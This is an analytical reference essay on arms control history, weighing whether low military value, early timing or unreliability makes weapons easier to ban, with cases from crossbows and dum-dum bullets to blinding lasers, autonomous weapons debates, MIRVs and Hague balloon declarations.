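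The military value of nuclear weapons has not prevented all limits on them. States have restricted where they may test or station these weapons, who may acquire them and, for a time, how many the two largest nuclear powers could deploy. All these rules let existing nuclear powers keep an arsenal. High military value is a greater obstacle to a ban than to a cap or other partial restriction.

### Limits on weapons that states valued

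Royse's claim, taken strictly, does not predict three arms control treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, which were then among the most prized weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of missile that both sides had deployed.

Competing in any of these weapons was expensive or dangerous for everyone. The naval powers feared the cost of another building race. A missile defence can also provoke a race, since the rival can respond by building more missiles. In a crisis, it may tempt its owner to strike first in the hope of stopping the rival's weakened retaliation. In the earlier worked example, these weapons would have a high *a* but also a high *c*. Each government wanted the weapon but had good reason to fear a world in which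 both sides kept building it.

The agreements also had practical advantages. The ABM and INF treaties needed only two parties, and the Washington treaty five. Scharre and Lamberth add that treaties like ABM and INF could work despite complicated rules because they governed what states built and deployed in peacetime, when the pressure to defect is lower than in battle. Compliance was also fairly easy to monitor. The Washington treaty had no provision for verification, each side monitored the ABM Treaty by its own means, such as satellites, and only the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

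None of the three treaties is still in force. Scharre and Lamberth call the naval limits short-lived, and say that the ABM and INF treaties succeeded during the Cold War but collapsed in a world of several major powers. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. In both cases, American officials were partly worried about missiles in countries that the treaty did not bind. Each treaty had lasted about thirty years, but depended on a particular balance of power between its parties. A change in the balance of power is less likely to undermine a ban on weapons that states have little interest in.

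### Problems with the evidence

A sceptic can object that the explanation is circular. If writers judge a weapon's value only after they know whether the ban held, they will tend to call the banned weapons ineffective and the surviving ones effective. Royse, for example, judged the balloons of 1899 with nearly thirty years of hindsight. More worryingly, two careful scholars disagree about whether chemical weapons are effective, which suggests that effectiveness explains less than it appears to. Watts thinks these weapons never offered enough advantage for anyone to consider them effective, and counts the ban on them as support for his theory, while Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations, and counts the same ban as an exception.

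A ban may also change how officials see a weapon. Crootof observes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty outlaws them. A ban could affect later assessments of a weapon's usefulness in the same way.

This objection does not apply to all of the evidence, because in some cases the judgement of military value came before the agreement. The United States gave up its biological weapons research on its own after concluding that such weapons had limited military use, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. When states renewed the 1899 balloon declaration in 1907, several of the original parties, including France, Germany, Japan and Russia, did not ratify the new version. Crootof suggests they were put off because the renewed text covered "other new methods of a similar nature", though the title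 of the 1899 declaration already mentioned similar methods. Aeroplanes had arrived in the meantime, so the same promise now meant giving up more military advantage. A proper test would require collecting defence ministries' views of each weapon from before negotiations began, which none of the three accounts does systematically.

Crootof's sample also has a selection problem, because it consists of commonly cited bans and attempted bans. It omits weapons that nobody tried to ban, including extremely useful ones, such as ordinary artillery, and failures that no one bothered to outlaw. To see how this could mislead, suppose there are 40 useful weapons and 40 nearly useless ones. Campaigners try to ban ten of the useful weapons and succeed twice, and they try to ban two of the useless ones and succeed both times. The success rate among attempts is 20 per cent for useful weapons and 100 per cent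 for useless ones. Yet states have banned two of the 40 weapons in each group, so a useless weapon is no more likely than a useful one to end up banned.

Royse's claim can still be true, because "easier to ban" is naturally read as a claim about how often attempted bans succeed. But campaigners do not choose their targets at random. They may have picked those two useless weapons because the injuries were unusually shocking. If so, public revulsion could explain the success just as well as low military value does. Watts notes that campaigners have begun to collect data on how poorly certain weapons perform, so perceived value now influences how they argue for a ban. Anyone who counts successful campaigns without allowing for how campaigners choose their targets and arguments will probably overstate how much a weapon's low military value helps a ban succeed.

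Finally, a weapon's value depends on who has it. A state that expects to lose from a weapon may want to ban it because it is effective. The Church's twelfth-century ban on the crossbow is the classic example. Watts thinks it was really meant to protect mounted nobles from a weapon that commoners could use against them. Centuries later, Britain had similar reasons to want submarines abolished, since they threatened its command of the sea.

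A weapon's effectiveness can therefore create demand for a ban, but it seldom produces an agreement because it also gives other states a reason to refuse. The crossbow spread despite efforts to ban it, and repeated attempts to abolish submarines failed. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the naval powers agreed to cap battleships, which all of them owned, but did not agree to a submarine ban, which would have helped Britain most. Watts finds that few attempts to preserve a military advantage through law have succeeded.

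There are exceptions. Leading states can try to keep a valuable weapon from spreading, and Scharre and Lamberth describe some export-control groups as security cartels for this reason. A leader may also give up a weapon if it expects its lead to be brief, as the experts expected with lasers. These cases suggest that the chance of a ban depends on how much the most reluctant state whose participation is essential would lose by giving up the weapon if its rivals did too. An average estimate of the weapon's value doesn't measure that loss.

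### Whether lasers are a precedent for autonomous weapons

In 2015 the ban on blinding lasers became the subject of a dispute. Human Rights Watch told CCW delegates that they should ban fully autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. By "fully autonomous" it meant weapons without meaningful human control. It found the same worries in both debates: harm to civilians, rapid spread to repressive governments and armed groups, and uncertainty about what existing law allowed. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which people not covered by a treaty are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

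Human Rights Watch was right that the ban on blinding lasers did not hamper legitimate uses of lasers, as governments in 1995 had feared it would. Twenty years later, armies still used lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons routinely used them to correct eyesight. A ban on one military use of a general technology need not restrict its other uses.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had very little in common. She combined her own factors with those of Watts and found only one, an active civil society campaign, that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments in 1995 knew what a blinding laser did and had other ways to achieve the same result. She argued that autonomous systems were already in service, could react faster than any human, and did some jobs that nothing else could.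 Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found some features that favoured regulation, but thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future, chiefly because nobody could yet tell how effective the weapons would be.

Some of this disagreement was about definitions. Human Rights Watch said fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof counted existing systems that can choose and attack targets on their own, such as the Aegis naval defence system in some modes. The two sides were also answering different questions. Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that a ban was all the more urgent. That may be right, but urgency does not make a ban easier to negotiate. Governments will be slow to give up a weapon that could transform war, and on this point Crootof had the better argument.

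Her argument gave weaker support to the claim that nothing could be done, which she did not make. She wanted states to negotiate a framework treaty on how armies may use autonomous weapons, because states will sometimes regulate what they refuse to prohibit. The laser ban may be a fair model for a narrower effort, since its negotiators banned one use of a technology that armies could do without and did not restrict the others.

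### Bans that forbid only what nobody wanted

Narrowing a ban makes states more willing to sign it but may leave it with nothing to forbid. Crootof argued in 2015 that states will join a treaty on autonomous weapons if it sets the threshold for autonomy very high, because it then exempts everything they have or expect to build soon, but will stay out if the threshold is low. She thought they would accept a ban only if it defined the weapons so narrowly that practically none qualified. Others have since criticized China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons for being this narrow.

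Critics say the laser ban already has some of this emptiness. An army may not use a laser designed to blind soldiers permanently, but it may burn them to death with a laser if it otherwise obeys the laws of war. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls this an apparent anomaly. In an earlier piece for Just Security, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, disputed the ICRC's claim that nothing could restore the sight of people blinded by lasers. He pointed to rapid progress in treating blindness and warned that a ban on a specific technology can rest on assumptions that soon become obsolete. His argument has some force, but a blinded conscript in a poor country would be unlikely to get the treatments he had in mind.

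An empty ban, one that forbids little, still has drawbacks. Negotiating any weapons treaty takes years of diplomatic effort and a good deal of money, and Watts points out that this leaves less for attempts at other treaties. Governments may also cite the treaty as evidence that they are dealing with a technology whose important uses remain unrestricted. And the success may mislead campaigners about what they can achieve against a weapon that armies value.

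An easy ban can still be useful later. Scharre and Lamberth find that successful limits often build on earlier ones: ancient rules against poison probably helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the landmine treaty probably made the one on cluster munitions possible. A ban that requires states to give up nothing today may also matter if the weapon improves, although that is when it is most likely to fail. Crootof thinks an earlier treaty will not be decisive once new technology has made a weapon more useful.

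One test of whether a ban was empty is what governments had to cancel because of it, and for blinding lasers this is unclear. In 1995 Human Rights Watch reported that the United States and China were developing lasers designed to injure eyesight. Watts cites reports of at least ten American laser weapon systems in development at the time, but says they seem to have been meant mainly to defeat optical sensors, which the treaty still allows. If Human Rights Watch was right about their purpose, the two countries gave up weapons they had paid to develop. If Watts was right, most of that work could continue, and the ban mainly ruled out a weapon that no army had yet adopted.

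## Whether acting before the weapon exists helps

States banned blinding lasers before any army had adopted them, so the ban may owe as much to its timing as to the weapon's modest value. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can still control a technology while it is young but know too little about its effects to justify doing so, and that once the damage is obvious, control is slow and expensive. The ICRC blog post on autonomous weapons applies his idea to arms control.

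### Why an early limit may be easier

Scharre and Lamberth see an advantage in early bans because an army can give up a weapon more easily before it has trained crews or written war plans around it. But they warn that armed forces' view of AI as a "game-changing" technology may hinder restraint, even where military spending does not match the talk.

If a technology has a civilian market, vested interests are more likely to exist before the weapon does. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, but observed that university laboratories and companies everywhere were already working on autonomous robots for commercial reasons. Such an industry may oppose a limit on weapons if it expects the limit to spread to its civilian products.

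The case for acting before the weapon exists depends partly on the premise that nobody knows who will lead. A government that might end up behind has a reason to prefer that nobody gets the weapon. Sauer thought a verifiable ban was the best solution as long as no state had autonomous weapons, because everyone would benefit and could spend the money on peaceful research instead. That is true only if every government seriously considers that it might lose the race.

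A simple example, made for this reference, shows how much depends on this. Two states are considering a ban on a weapon that one of them will develop first. Compared with a world in which neither has it, the leader will gain 6 and the laggard will lose 10. A state that puts its own chance of leading at *q* expects competition to be worth

6*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 16*q* − 10.

A ban is worth 0, so the state accepts one if *q* is at most 0.625. If both governments think the odds are even, each expects to lose 2 by competing, and both accept. If each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each expects to gain 1.2, and both refuse. Their estimates cannot both be right, and their combined loss from the race will be 4 whoever wins.

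Ignorance about who will lead helps the two governments agree on a ban only while it is nearly complete. If they agree about the odds, both accept a ban only when each side's chance of leading is between 0.375 and 0.625. A favourite with a 0.9 chance expects to gain 4.4 from competing, so it refuses. Its rival expects to lose 8.4 and could offer concessions worth, say, 6 in return for a ban, but these would have to come from another part of their relationship, such as trade.

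The threshold also depends on how much the laggard would lose. If that loss were 40, a state would accept a ban with *q* as high as 0.87, so two governments that each put *q* at 0.7 would both sign. Uncertainty about who will lead should help most with weapons that would devastate the loser, provided governments recognise the danger in advance.

### Why an early limit may be harder

Uncertainty also makes early limits harder to negotiate, because a government cannot tell how much it would be giving up. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states may strongly resist holding back development of a weapon that looks particularly valuable. Negotiators have to rely on forecasts, even though the weapon may turn out to have little value.

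Campaigners who act before a weapon is used also have no photographs of the injured to show officials, who have to imagine the injuries instead. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. Similarly, according to the ICRC blog post, many governments dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction until companies began offering them for sale.

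People who write an early rule must guess how the technology will develop. If they guess wrong, the rule may miss the dangerous version of the weapon or forbid a harmless one. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague made rules about bombing from balloons, expanding bullets and gas shells, all of which did cause trouble. Scharre and Lamberth think the delegates chose the right technologies but based the rules on assumptions that proved false.

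To get around these difficulties, Bell and Futter (2018), in *Reports of the Death of Arms Control Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, suggest that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council start with dangers they already agree on and work up from shared norms to binding limits. Their example is cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, which might cause an accidental launch. They doubt that any state would object to the statement that such attacks on its own systems are a bad idea. But a government can believe this and still want to be able to attack its rival's systems, so its agreement at this stage would be weak evidence that it will accept a limit.

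### A study of three early rules

Few researchers have tested these arguments against history. Sarah Percy and Neil Renic, who drew the distinction between *ex ante* and later regulation, did so in *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025). They examined the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the regulation of aerial bombing from 1899 onwards, and the campaign against blinding lasers.

Percy and Renic took these cases from what they call a surprisingly small number of attempts to regulate a weapon in advance. The three cases differ in period, kind of weapon and reputation for success, so a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to belong to one era. Because every case is an early rule, the study can show how early regulation works but not whether it works better than waiting. They leave that comparison to future research.

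They partly agree with Royse about military value. An early ban has the best chance when states expect the weapon to be of little use and it clearly conflicts with existing moral and legal norms. But they also found that states can support a ban because they expect the weapon to be useful, if they think a rival would benefit more. Britain refused the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, then favoured extending it in 1907 because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. Governments also tend to hear exaggerated accounts of what a new technology will do, which makes the most powerful ones more inclined to invest than to negotiate.

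Their other main finding concerns shock, their term for public outrage at a weapon's effects. Campaigners use shock to get a subject onto the agenda and to discredit opponents. An unused weapon causes no such outrage, so its critics have to create it by comparing the weapon to something people already condemn. The laser campaign did this by invoking the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In 1868 shock mattered less, because governments had only to persuade one another, and most of them already found the pace of change in firearms alarming.

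This finding weakens the claim that early campaigns must fail because the weapon has no victims yet. It also means that early campaigns depend on older ones, so a weapon that resembles poison gas is easier to condemn in advance than one with no obvious predecessor, however dangerous the second is.

Percy and Renic argue that early rules have value even when they fail. They propose judging each rule both by its effect on the weapon and by what later negotiators built on it. Rules against bombing towns failed badly in both world wars. Yet in the 1930s the League of Nations used draft rules from 1923 to condemn the bombing of cities, and in 1977 states finally agreed on formal rules for air attacks on land targets.

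That history shows continuity, but it is weak evidence that the earlier attempts led to the 1977 rules. By then governments had also experienced two world wars, and they might have written similar rules anyway. The claim is also hard to disprove, since almost any failed rule will have a successor if one waits long enough. Supporting it would require documented cases of negotiators using the old rule to win an argument they might otherwise have lost.

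### From explosive to expanding bullets

The history of bullets contains such a case. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, roughly the weight of a 30-millimetre shell. Its preamble justified the ban with a principle that applied to other weapons too. It said that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, so weapons that needlessly add to the suffering of disabled men are contrary to humanity.

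Britain relied on advanced weapons to make up for its small army, and insisted on a clause limiting the declaration to wars between signatories. Almost all the signatories were European powers, so British troops remained free to use explosive bullets in colonial wars.

In the 1890s British officers found that the small, hard bullets of their new rifles made narrow wounds that rarely killed at once. A munitions works at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded when it entered the body. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, notes that bullets made before the middle of the nineteenth century were typically soft lead and also tended to expand on impact. Harder casings had largely ended this expansion, and the dum-dum bullet was designed to restore it.

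In 1898 critics in Parliament asked whether the bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration. The government correctly replied that it did not explode, but found it harder to answer the charge that it ignored the declaration's spirit. At The Hague the following year, Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, defended the bullet by saying that "civilized" soldiers stopped fighting when wounded, while a "savage" would keep charging with two or three bullets in him. Historians have generally concluded from this racist argument that Britain wanted the bullets for colonial wars. Some research suggests that it also wanted to keep them for use in Europe and tried to hide this.

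The other delegations did not accept Ardagh's case. The president of the commission handling the matter noted that the proposed wording resembled language Britain had approved in 1868. The final declaration, in the ICRC text, prohibits bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban out of concern for its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet.

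This is good evidence for Percy and Renic's claim, because an opponent used the earlier rule against Britain during the negotiation. It doesn't prove that the rule decided the outcome, since Britain's rivals expected the ban to hurt Britain most and so had reason to support it anyway. The 1899 ban was also hardly pre-emptive, since Britain was already making the bullets. But the ban has lasted, and the US military still legally reviews every new bullet before adopting it. Police forces regularly use expanding bullets, which suggests that armies observe the ban because of its history rather than because these wounds are uniquely terrible.

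### Gas shells and Mahan's objection

The delegates at The Hague knew much less about gas shells, because no army had a working one. The ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread such gases. The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed if any other state joined the fighting. The opening lines refer to the sentiments of the St Petersburg Declaration, another sign that negotiators were building on the earlier text.

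Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that nobody had yet developed such a shell, so nobody could prove that it was inhumane or unnecessarily cruel, and that it might turn out to be decisive in war. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. According to *Weapons of Warfare*, an American newspaper article from the time of the Boer War, both Mahan and Britain's Sir John Fisher refused to sign.

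Mahan's standard was too strict because it would rule out any ban before a weapon was used. It required proof of cruelty, and that proof consists of casualties. The other delegates could reasonably rely on what everyone knew about poison. But Mahan was right that they did not know what gas could do in battle, and signing the declaration did not change that.

Scharre and Lamberth think this ignorance helps explain what happened in the First World War. In October 1914 the German army fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, and in January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions. Neither attack had any effect. By the spring every army was desperate to break the stalemate, and gas seemed worth another attempt. Germany also feared that France would use it first, and mistaken American newspaper reports about a French gas shell may have increased that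 fear.

On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres released about 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters. France and Britain protested that this was illegal. Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles, but its earlier use of gas shells undermined that defence. Within months Britain was using gas too, and both sides soon fired it from artillery. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1 per cent of the dead.

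In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used them on the battlefield. A treaty existed in both world wars, so the treaty alone cannot explain why they used so little gas in the second. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that by then governments knew gas would not change the outcome and would only bring retaliation in kind. On this account, the early ban failed because nobody yet knew how useful gas would be, and a later one held once armies had learned that it was not very useful.

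Percy and Renic instead cite the political scientist Richard Price, who argues that the norm against gas survived the First World War because the 1899 conference had already brought gas under legal rules. Both accounts may be right, since the early declaration could have helped make gas shameful while experience made it easy to give up. But of the two, only experience changed sharply between 1915 and 1939.

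Even after the war, some advocates of gas returned to Mahan's reasoning, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. They argued that wartime delivery methods had been crude and that stronger poisons had reached the front too late for a proper test. Waiting until an army has used a weapon will not always settle disputes about its value, because supporters can say that the next version will be better.

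### Writing a rule for a weapon nobody has seen

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from these early texts that negotiators can write detailed definitions and exceptions for weapons that already exist, but are unlikely to predict the details of a new technology. They therefore argue that a pre-emptive rule should address what a weapon is meant to do, as the ban on lasers intended to blind does, rather than technical features that may change.

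The St Petersburg Declaration supports this advice. Its 400-gram limit is obsolete, since armies now routinely use tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment, all of which the text technically forbids. But armies have generally not adopted bullets intended to explode inside a person, which the declaration was meant to prevent.

The gas declaration is a less clear-cut case. Germany claimed a loophole in a technical word, "projectiles". But the phrase about purpose was just as easy to evade, because spreading gas would not have been the "sole object" of a shell that also scattered shrapnel.

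Captain William Crozier, an American army delegate, proposed a more general rule than one describing how a dum-dum was made. It would have forbidden any bullet that did more than was necessary to put a man out of action at once. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by another American delegate, records that the conference never voted on this amendment. Crozier's wording could have covered designs that nobody had thought of. It would also have let each government decide what was necessary, and Ardagh had already claimed that the dum-dum was necessary against some enemies.

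Rules about intent therefore remain applicable as weapons change, but they are difficult to enforce. An inspector can weigh a bullet or measure a missile but cannot observe what its designer intended. To address this, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of rule. It forbids toxic chemicals meant for use as weapons, whatever their composition, and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. The parties can update the lists more easily than the treaty itself.

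### Early success in space and on the seabed

A ban on weapons in a particular place requires almost no prediction about their design. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them from installing such weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. Negotiators did not need to know what an orbiting or seabed weapon would look like, because the bans covered every design.

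The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty are both still in force. Few countries could have put weapons in space or on the seabed, so few had to cooperate. The treaties also require little verification. Parties to the Outer Space Treaty may visit each other's installations on the moon, and a state that suspects a breach of the Seabed Treaty can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

But these treaties are weak evidence about the effect of timing alone, because the weapons were unattractive as well as new. Missiles on land and in submarines could already reach their targets, so a warhead in orbit or fixed to the seabed would have added little. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons into new places, such as the moon and Antarctica, have succeeded only where the limit was clear and the military value was low. A weapon that at least one side badly wanted would be a better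 test of early action.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s the United States was developing missiles that could carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. It first flight-tested them in 1968. American and Soviet talks on limiting long-range missiles opened in November 1969, before either side had deployed the new missiles. The United States began to deploy them in 1970, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973.

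In 1970 the American and Soviet governments each proposed a ban on missiles carrying several separately targeted warheads, on terms the other would not accept. The American version prohibited further tests, which would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first test, and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet version allowed tests but prohibited production and deployment, without inspections. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Within a few years both countries had deployed the weapon, and each had more reason to fear a first strike, since one missile could now destroy several of the other side's on the ground. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

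In the first example, the United States already had a high *q*. It did not help much that no weapon had been deployed yet, because the American government knew it was ahead and expected to benefit.

The case also shows that acting early can make an agreement easier to monitor, an advantage the usual arguments leave out. Each country could observe the other's missile tests from outside its territory, so a test ban adopted before either side finished testing would have been fairly easy to monitor. After successful tests, satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside each one. For some weapons, testing is the last stage that a rival can easily watch, so an agreement reached later requires more intrusive inspections.

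### Banning now or waiting to learn more

Both sides would probably have been better off without multiple-warhead missiles, but some new weapons make both sides safer. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles, for example, reduce the pressure to fire first because they can hide. An early ban can therefore be a mistake even if everyone obeys it.

A second example made for this reference compares the choices. A new weapon will prove to be worth either +4 or −6 to both of two states, with equal odds, and they will learn which only later. A permanent ban now is worth 0. If they wait, they keep the weapon if it proves good. If it proves bad, they have a chance *r* of still agreeing to ban it before it does any harm. Waiting is then worth

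½ × 4 + ½ × (1 − *r*) × (−6) = 3*r* − 1

to each state. The permanent ban is better only if *r* is below one third. Having no chance of a later ban makes waiting worth −1, while a certain later ban makes it worth 2.

The arguments about armies and bureaucracies matter here. If a weapon becomes entrenched as soon as it enters service, *r* is low and governments should act early. If they can still give it up after seeing what it does, as they largely did with gas, waiting is better. But the example assumes that a late ban comes before any harm, and gas killed tens of thousands of people before governments largely gave it up.

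An expiry clause changes the comparison. Suppose the states ban the weapon for a fixed term and learn its value through research in the meantime. They let the ban end if the weapon proves good, and renew it with probability *s* if the weapon proves bad. The temporary ban is worth 3*s* − 1, so it is better than waiting whenever renewing a ban is easier than negotiating one after deployment, and better than a permanent ban if *s* is above one third.

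The clause could instead keep the ban in place after a review date unless both states agree to end it. A bad weapon then stays banned, and a good one becomes available with probability *u*, so the arrangement is worth 2*u*. The table compares the options for *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.6.

| Choice | Value to each state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never ban | −1 | −1 |
| Wait, then try to ban a bad weapon | 3*r* − 1 | −0.4 |
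| Ban now, permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Ban now, ending unless both renew | 3*s* − 1 | 0.8 |
| Ban now, continuing unless both end it | 2*u* | 1.2 |

There is good reason to expect *s* to be higher than *r*, because no army has come to rely on the weapon under a temporary ban. The difference will be small if governments spend that time preparing to deploy the weapon as soon as the ban ends. A strict ban on research creates another problem, because states may know no more when the ban expires than they did when they signed it.

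The example also assumes that the weapon turns out equally good or bad for both states. If research shows that one state would gain and the other lose, the likely winner will let a temporary ban expire, as several powers did with the balloon ban once they had aircraft. A ban that continues by default protects the likely loser better, because either state can keep it in force. For the same reason, a government that expects to lead will be less willing to sign it.

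## Whether unreliable weapons are easier to ban

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons is a good test of the idea that states will give up a weapon more readily if it works badly. Balloons could not hit a chosen target, but the ban lasted only five years because an American delegate persuaded the conference that later aircraft might be able to.

People call a weapon unreliable for different reasons. It may work but hit the wrong place. It may fail to function, as a bomb does when it lands without exploding. Or it may behave unpredictably, as targeting software can where its designers never tested it.

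Unreliability could make a weapon easier to ban because it lowers the weapon's military value, so a government gives up less, and because it endangers civilians, which strengthens campaigners' case. But a weapon can endanger civilians without being much less useful to an army. Suppose a shell scatters 100 bomblets and 10 per cent of them do not explode. An army can make up for this by firing about 11 per cent more shells, so the failures give it little reason to accept a ban. But 1,000 shells would leave 10,000 unexploded bomblets in the fields, which gives farmers a strong reason to want a ban.

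Armies care more when a weapon's failures hurt their own side. In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice released unmanned balloons carrying bombs. According to most accounts cited in Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), the wind blew the balloons back over the Austrian lines.

### The argument for a temporary ban

When Russia proposed the balloon ban in 1899, armies used balloons mainly for observation, because a free balloon went wherever the wind took it. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, the French had sent 64 balloons out of the city with passengers and dispatches, but none managed to get back in.

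Some delegates objected to bombing from the air in principle. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands said that it resembled treachery because soldiers could not guard against it. General Mounier of France pointed to the danger to civilians. A subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

A week later Captain Crozier, who had voted for the permanent ban, asked the delegates to limit it to five years. Existing balloons could not be steered and carried few explosives, he said, and their bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on both soldiers and civilians. But he argued that better aircraft might let an army strike at the decisive point of a battle, which would end the fighting sooner and spare people elsewhere. Nobody had experience with such aircraft, so the delegates would be banning them permanently without knowing what they could do. Governments could extend the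 ban later if improved aircraft still proved indiscriminate. Russia's delegate pressed for at least ten years, but the commission unanimously accepted five.

Crozier called this a humanitarian argument, and it partly was. But the military and humanitarian cases for the ban both depended on the fact that aircraft could not yet be aimed, so both would weaken once somebody built one that could. Poortugael's objection would still apply, because a soldier on the ground can't guard against an accurate bomb any better than an inaccurate one.

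Royse went through the debates speech by speech and concluded that the ban passed because free balloons were useless as bombers. No delegation opposed the part of the proposal that dealt with these balloons. The delegations disagreed about machines that nobody had perfected yet, and Mounier himself said that better balloons might become a lawful means of war.

Royse also suspected national motives. The United States government had given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a man. Russia's most recent attempt at a steerable airship had ended in disaster while its builders were inflating it, and inventors in France and Germany were doing better. These facts fit the positions the American and Russian delegates took. But Royse inferred the motives from circumstances, and the conference record does not mention aeroplanes.

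The balloon's unreliability clearly made agreement easier, but it also meant that the ban restrained very little. France and Germany both ratified it in 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and neither gave up anything it could have used to much effect at the time.

### Steerable airships and the vote of 1907

By the time Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years, in August 1907, engineers had built steerable airships. The French airship *La Patrie* had carried the prime minister and the war minister around Paris, and reports had reached The Hague that a German airship could travel at thirty miles an hour.

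The conference still voted to renew the ban, by 29 to 8 with 7 abstentions, and at Britain's suggestion extended it to the end of a planned third peace conference. France, Germany and Russia voted against. The French delegation repeated Crozier's case against a permanent ban and said the ordinary rules of land warfare were enough for aircraft. Germany had earlier offered to support renewal if everyone else did. Japan abstained because the great military powers disagreed, and said it would have to go on studying air warfare. Italy never signed, but it is not listed among the states that voted no or abstained, though writers sometimes count it among the opponents.

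A historical note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* attributes the great powers' reluctance to progress in flight. That is probably right for France and Germany, but it doesn't explain every vote. Persia and Montenegro also voted no, and they almost certainly weren't protecting airship programmes. The United States supported renewal, although its delegate had first argued for waiting to see what aircraft could do. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) confirms that the United States and Britain were the only great powers to ratify, both in 1909.

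The same engineering improvement therefore turned some governments against the ban and made others keener on it, notably Britain, which feared for its navy.

The renewed ban covered very few wars, because it applied only if every state in the fighting had accepted it. In November 1911, during its war with the Ottoman Empire, Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament that month that Turkey had signed the declaration and Italy had not, according to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates. In 1923 a member of Parliament asked why Britain did not observe the rule at least against enemies without aircraft. Sir Samuel Hoare replied that very few powers had ratified it, according to Hansard (1923). The third peace conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force.

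### Limits on what aircraft could bomb

Governments also tried to restrict the targets of bombing. In 1907 they added the words "by whatever means" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, so that it covered attacks from the air. A commission of jurists drafted fuller rules in 1923, including a ban on bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but states never adopted them. The American Hoover Plan of 1932 would have abolished bombers. It failed partly because some governments thought civil aircraft could be used as bombers instead.

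Inaccuracy made the rules on targets harder to follow. A pilot who cannot hit a particular factory cannot obey an order to bomb only factories. This helps explain why the early wartime restraint that Scharre and Lamberth describe did not last. Inaccuracy is therefore an argument for banning a weapon completely rather than limiting how armies use it, since they can obey a complete ban however inaccurate the weapon is.

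Royse thought that whatever safety civilians had came from the mechanical limits of weapons. London had been safe from bombardment because no gun on the Continent could reach it, but aircraft could reach it long before anyone could aim bombs well. In the Second World War the major air forces could destroy whole cities but could not reliably hit military targets without hitting the homes around them. Engineers had improved steering, range and load much sooner than accuracy, although Crozier had expected aircraft to become precise as they became useful. As a result, bombers were for decades too valuable to give up and about as indiscriminate as the critics of balloons had feared.

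### Rules that require a weapon to be reliable

States can agree to allow only versions of an unreliable weapon that work properly, instead of banning it. In 1907, Italy proposed that any military balloon must be steerable and carry a military crew. A committee approved the proposal by 21 votes to 8, according to a press report from that August, Papers Past's *Peace Conference*. The French and German delegates dissented, as The Spectator reported, although both countries had steerable airships. The final declaration did not include the proposal.

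The same conference did adopt a reliability standard for sea mines that explode on contact with a ship. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War had broken loose and kept sinking merchant ships after the fighting ended. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 required mines to become harmless once they broke loose, and torpedoes once they missed. It did not limit how many mines navies could lay, and countries with older models promised only to convert them "as soon as possible".

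States later took the same approach to landmines. The first CCW protocol on mines, from 1980, had limited support and poor adherence, according to *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a report by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares. In 1996 states amended it to include numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Most of these mines must destroy themselves within a month, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must disable nearly all the rest. Governments could postpone meeting the standards for up to nine years.

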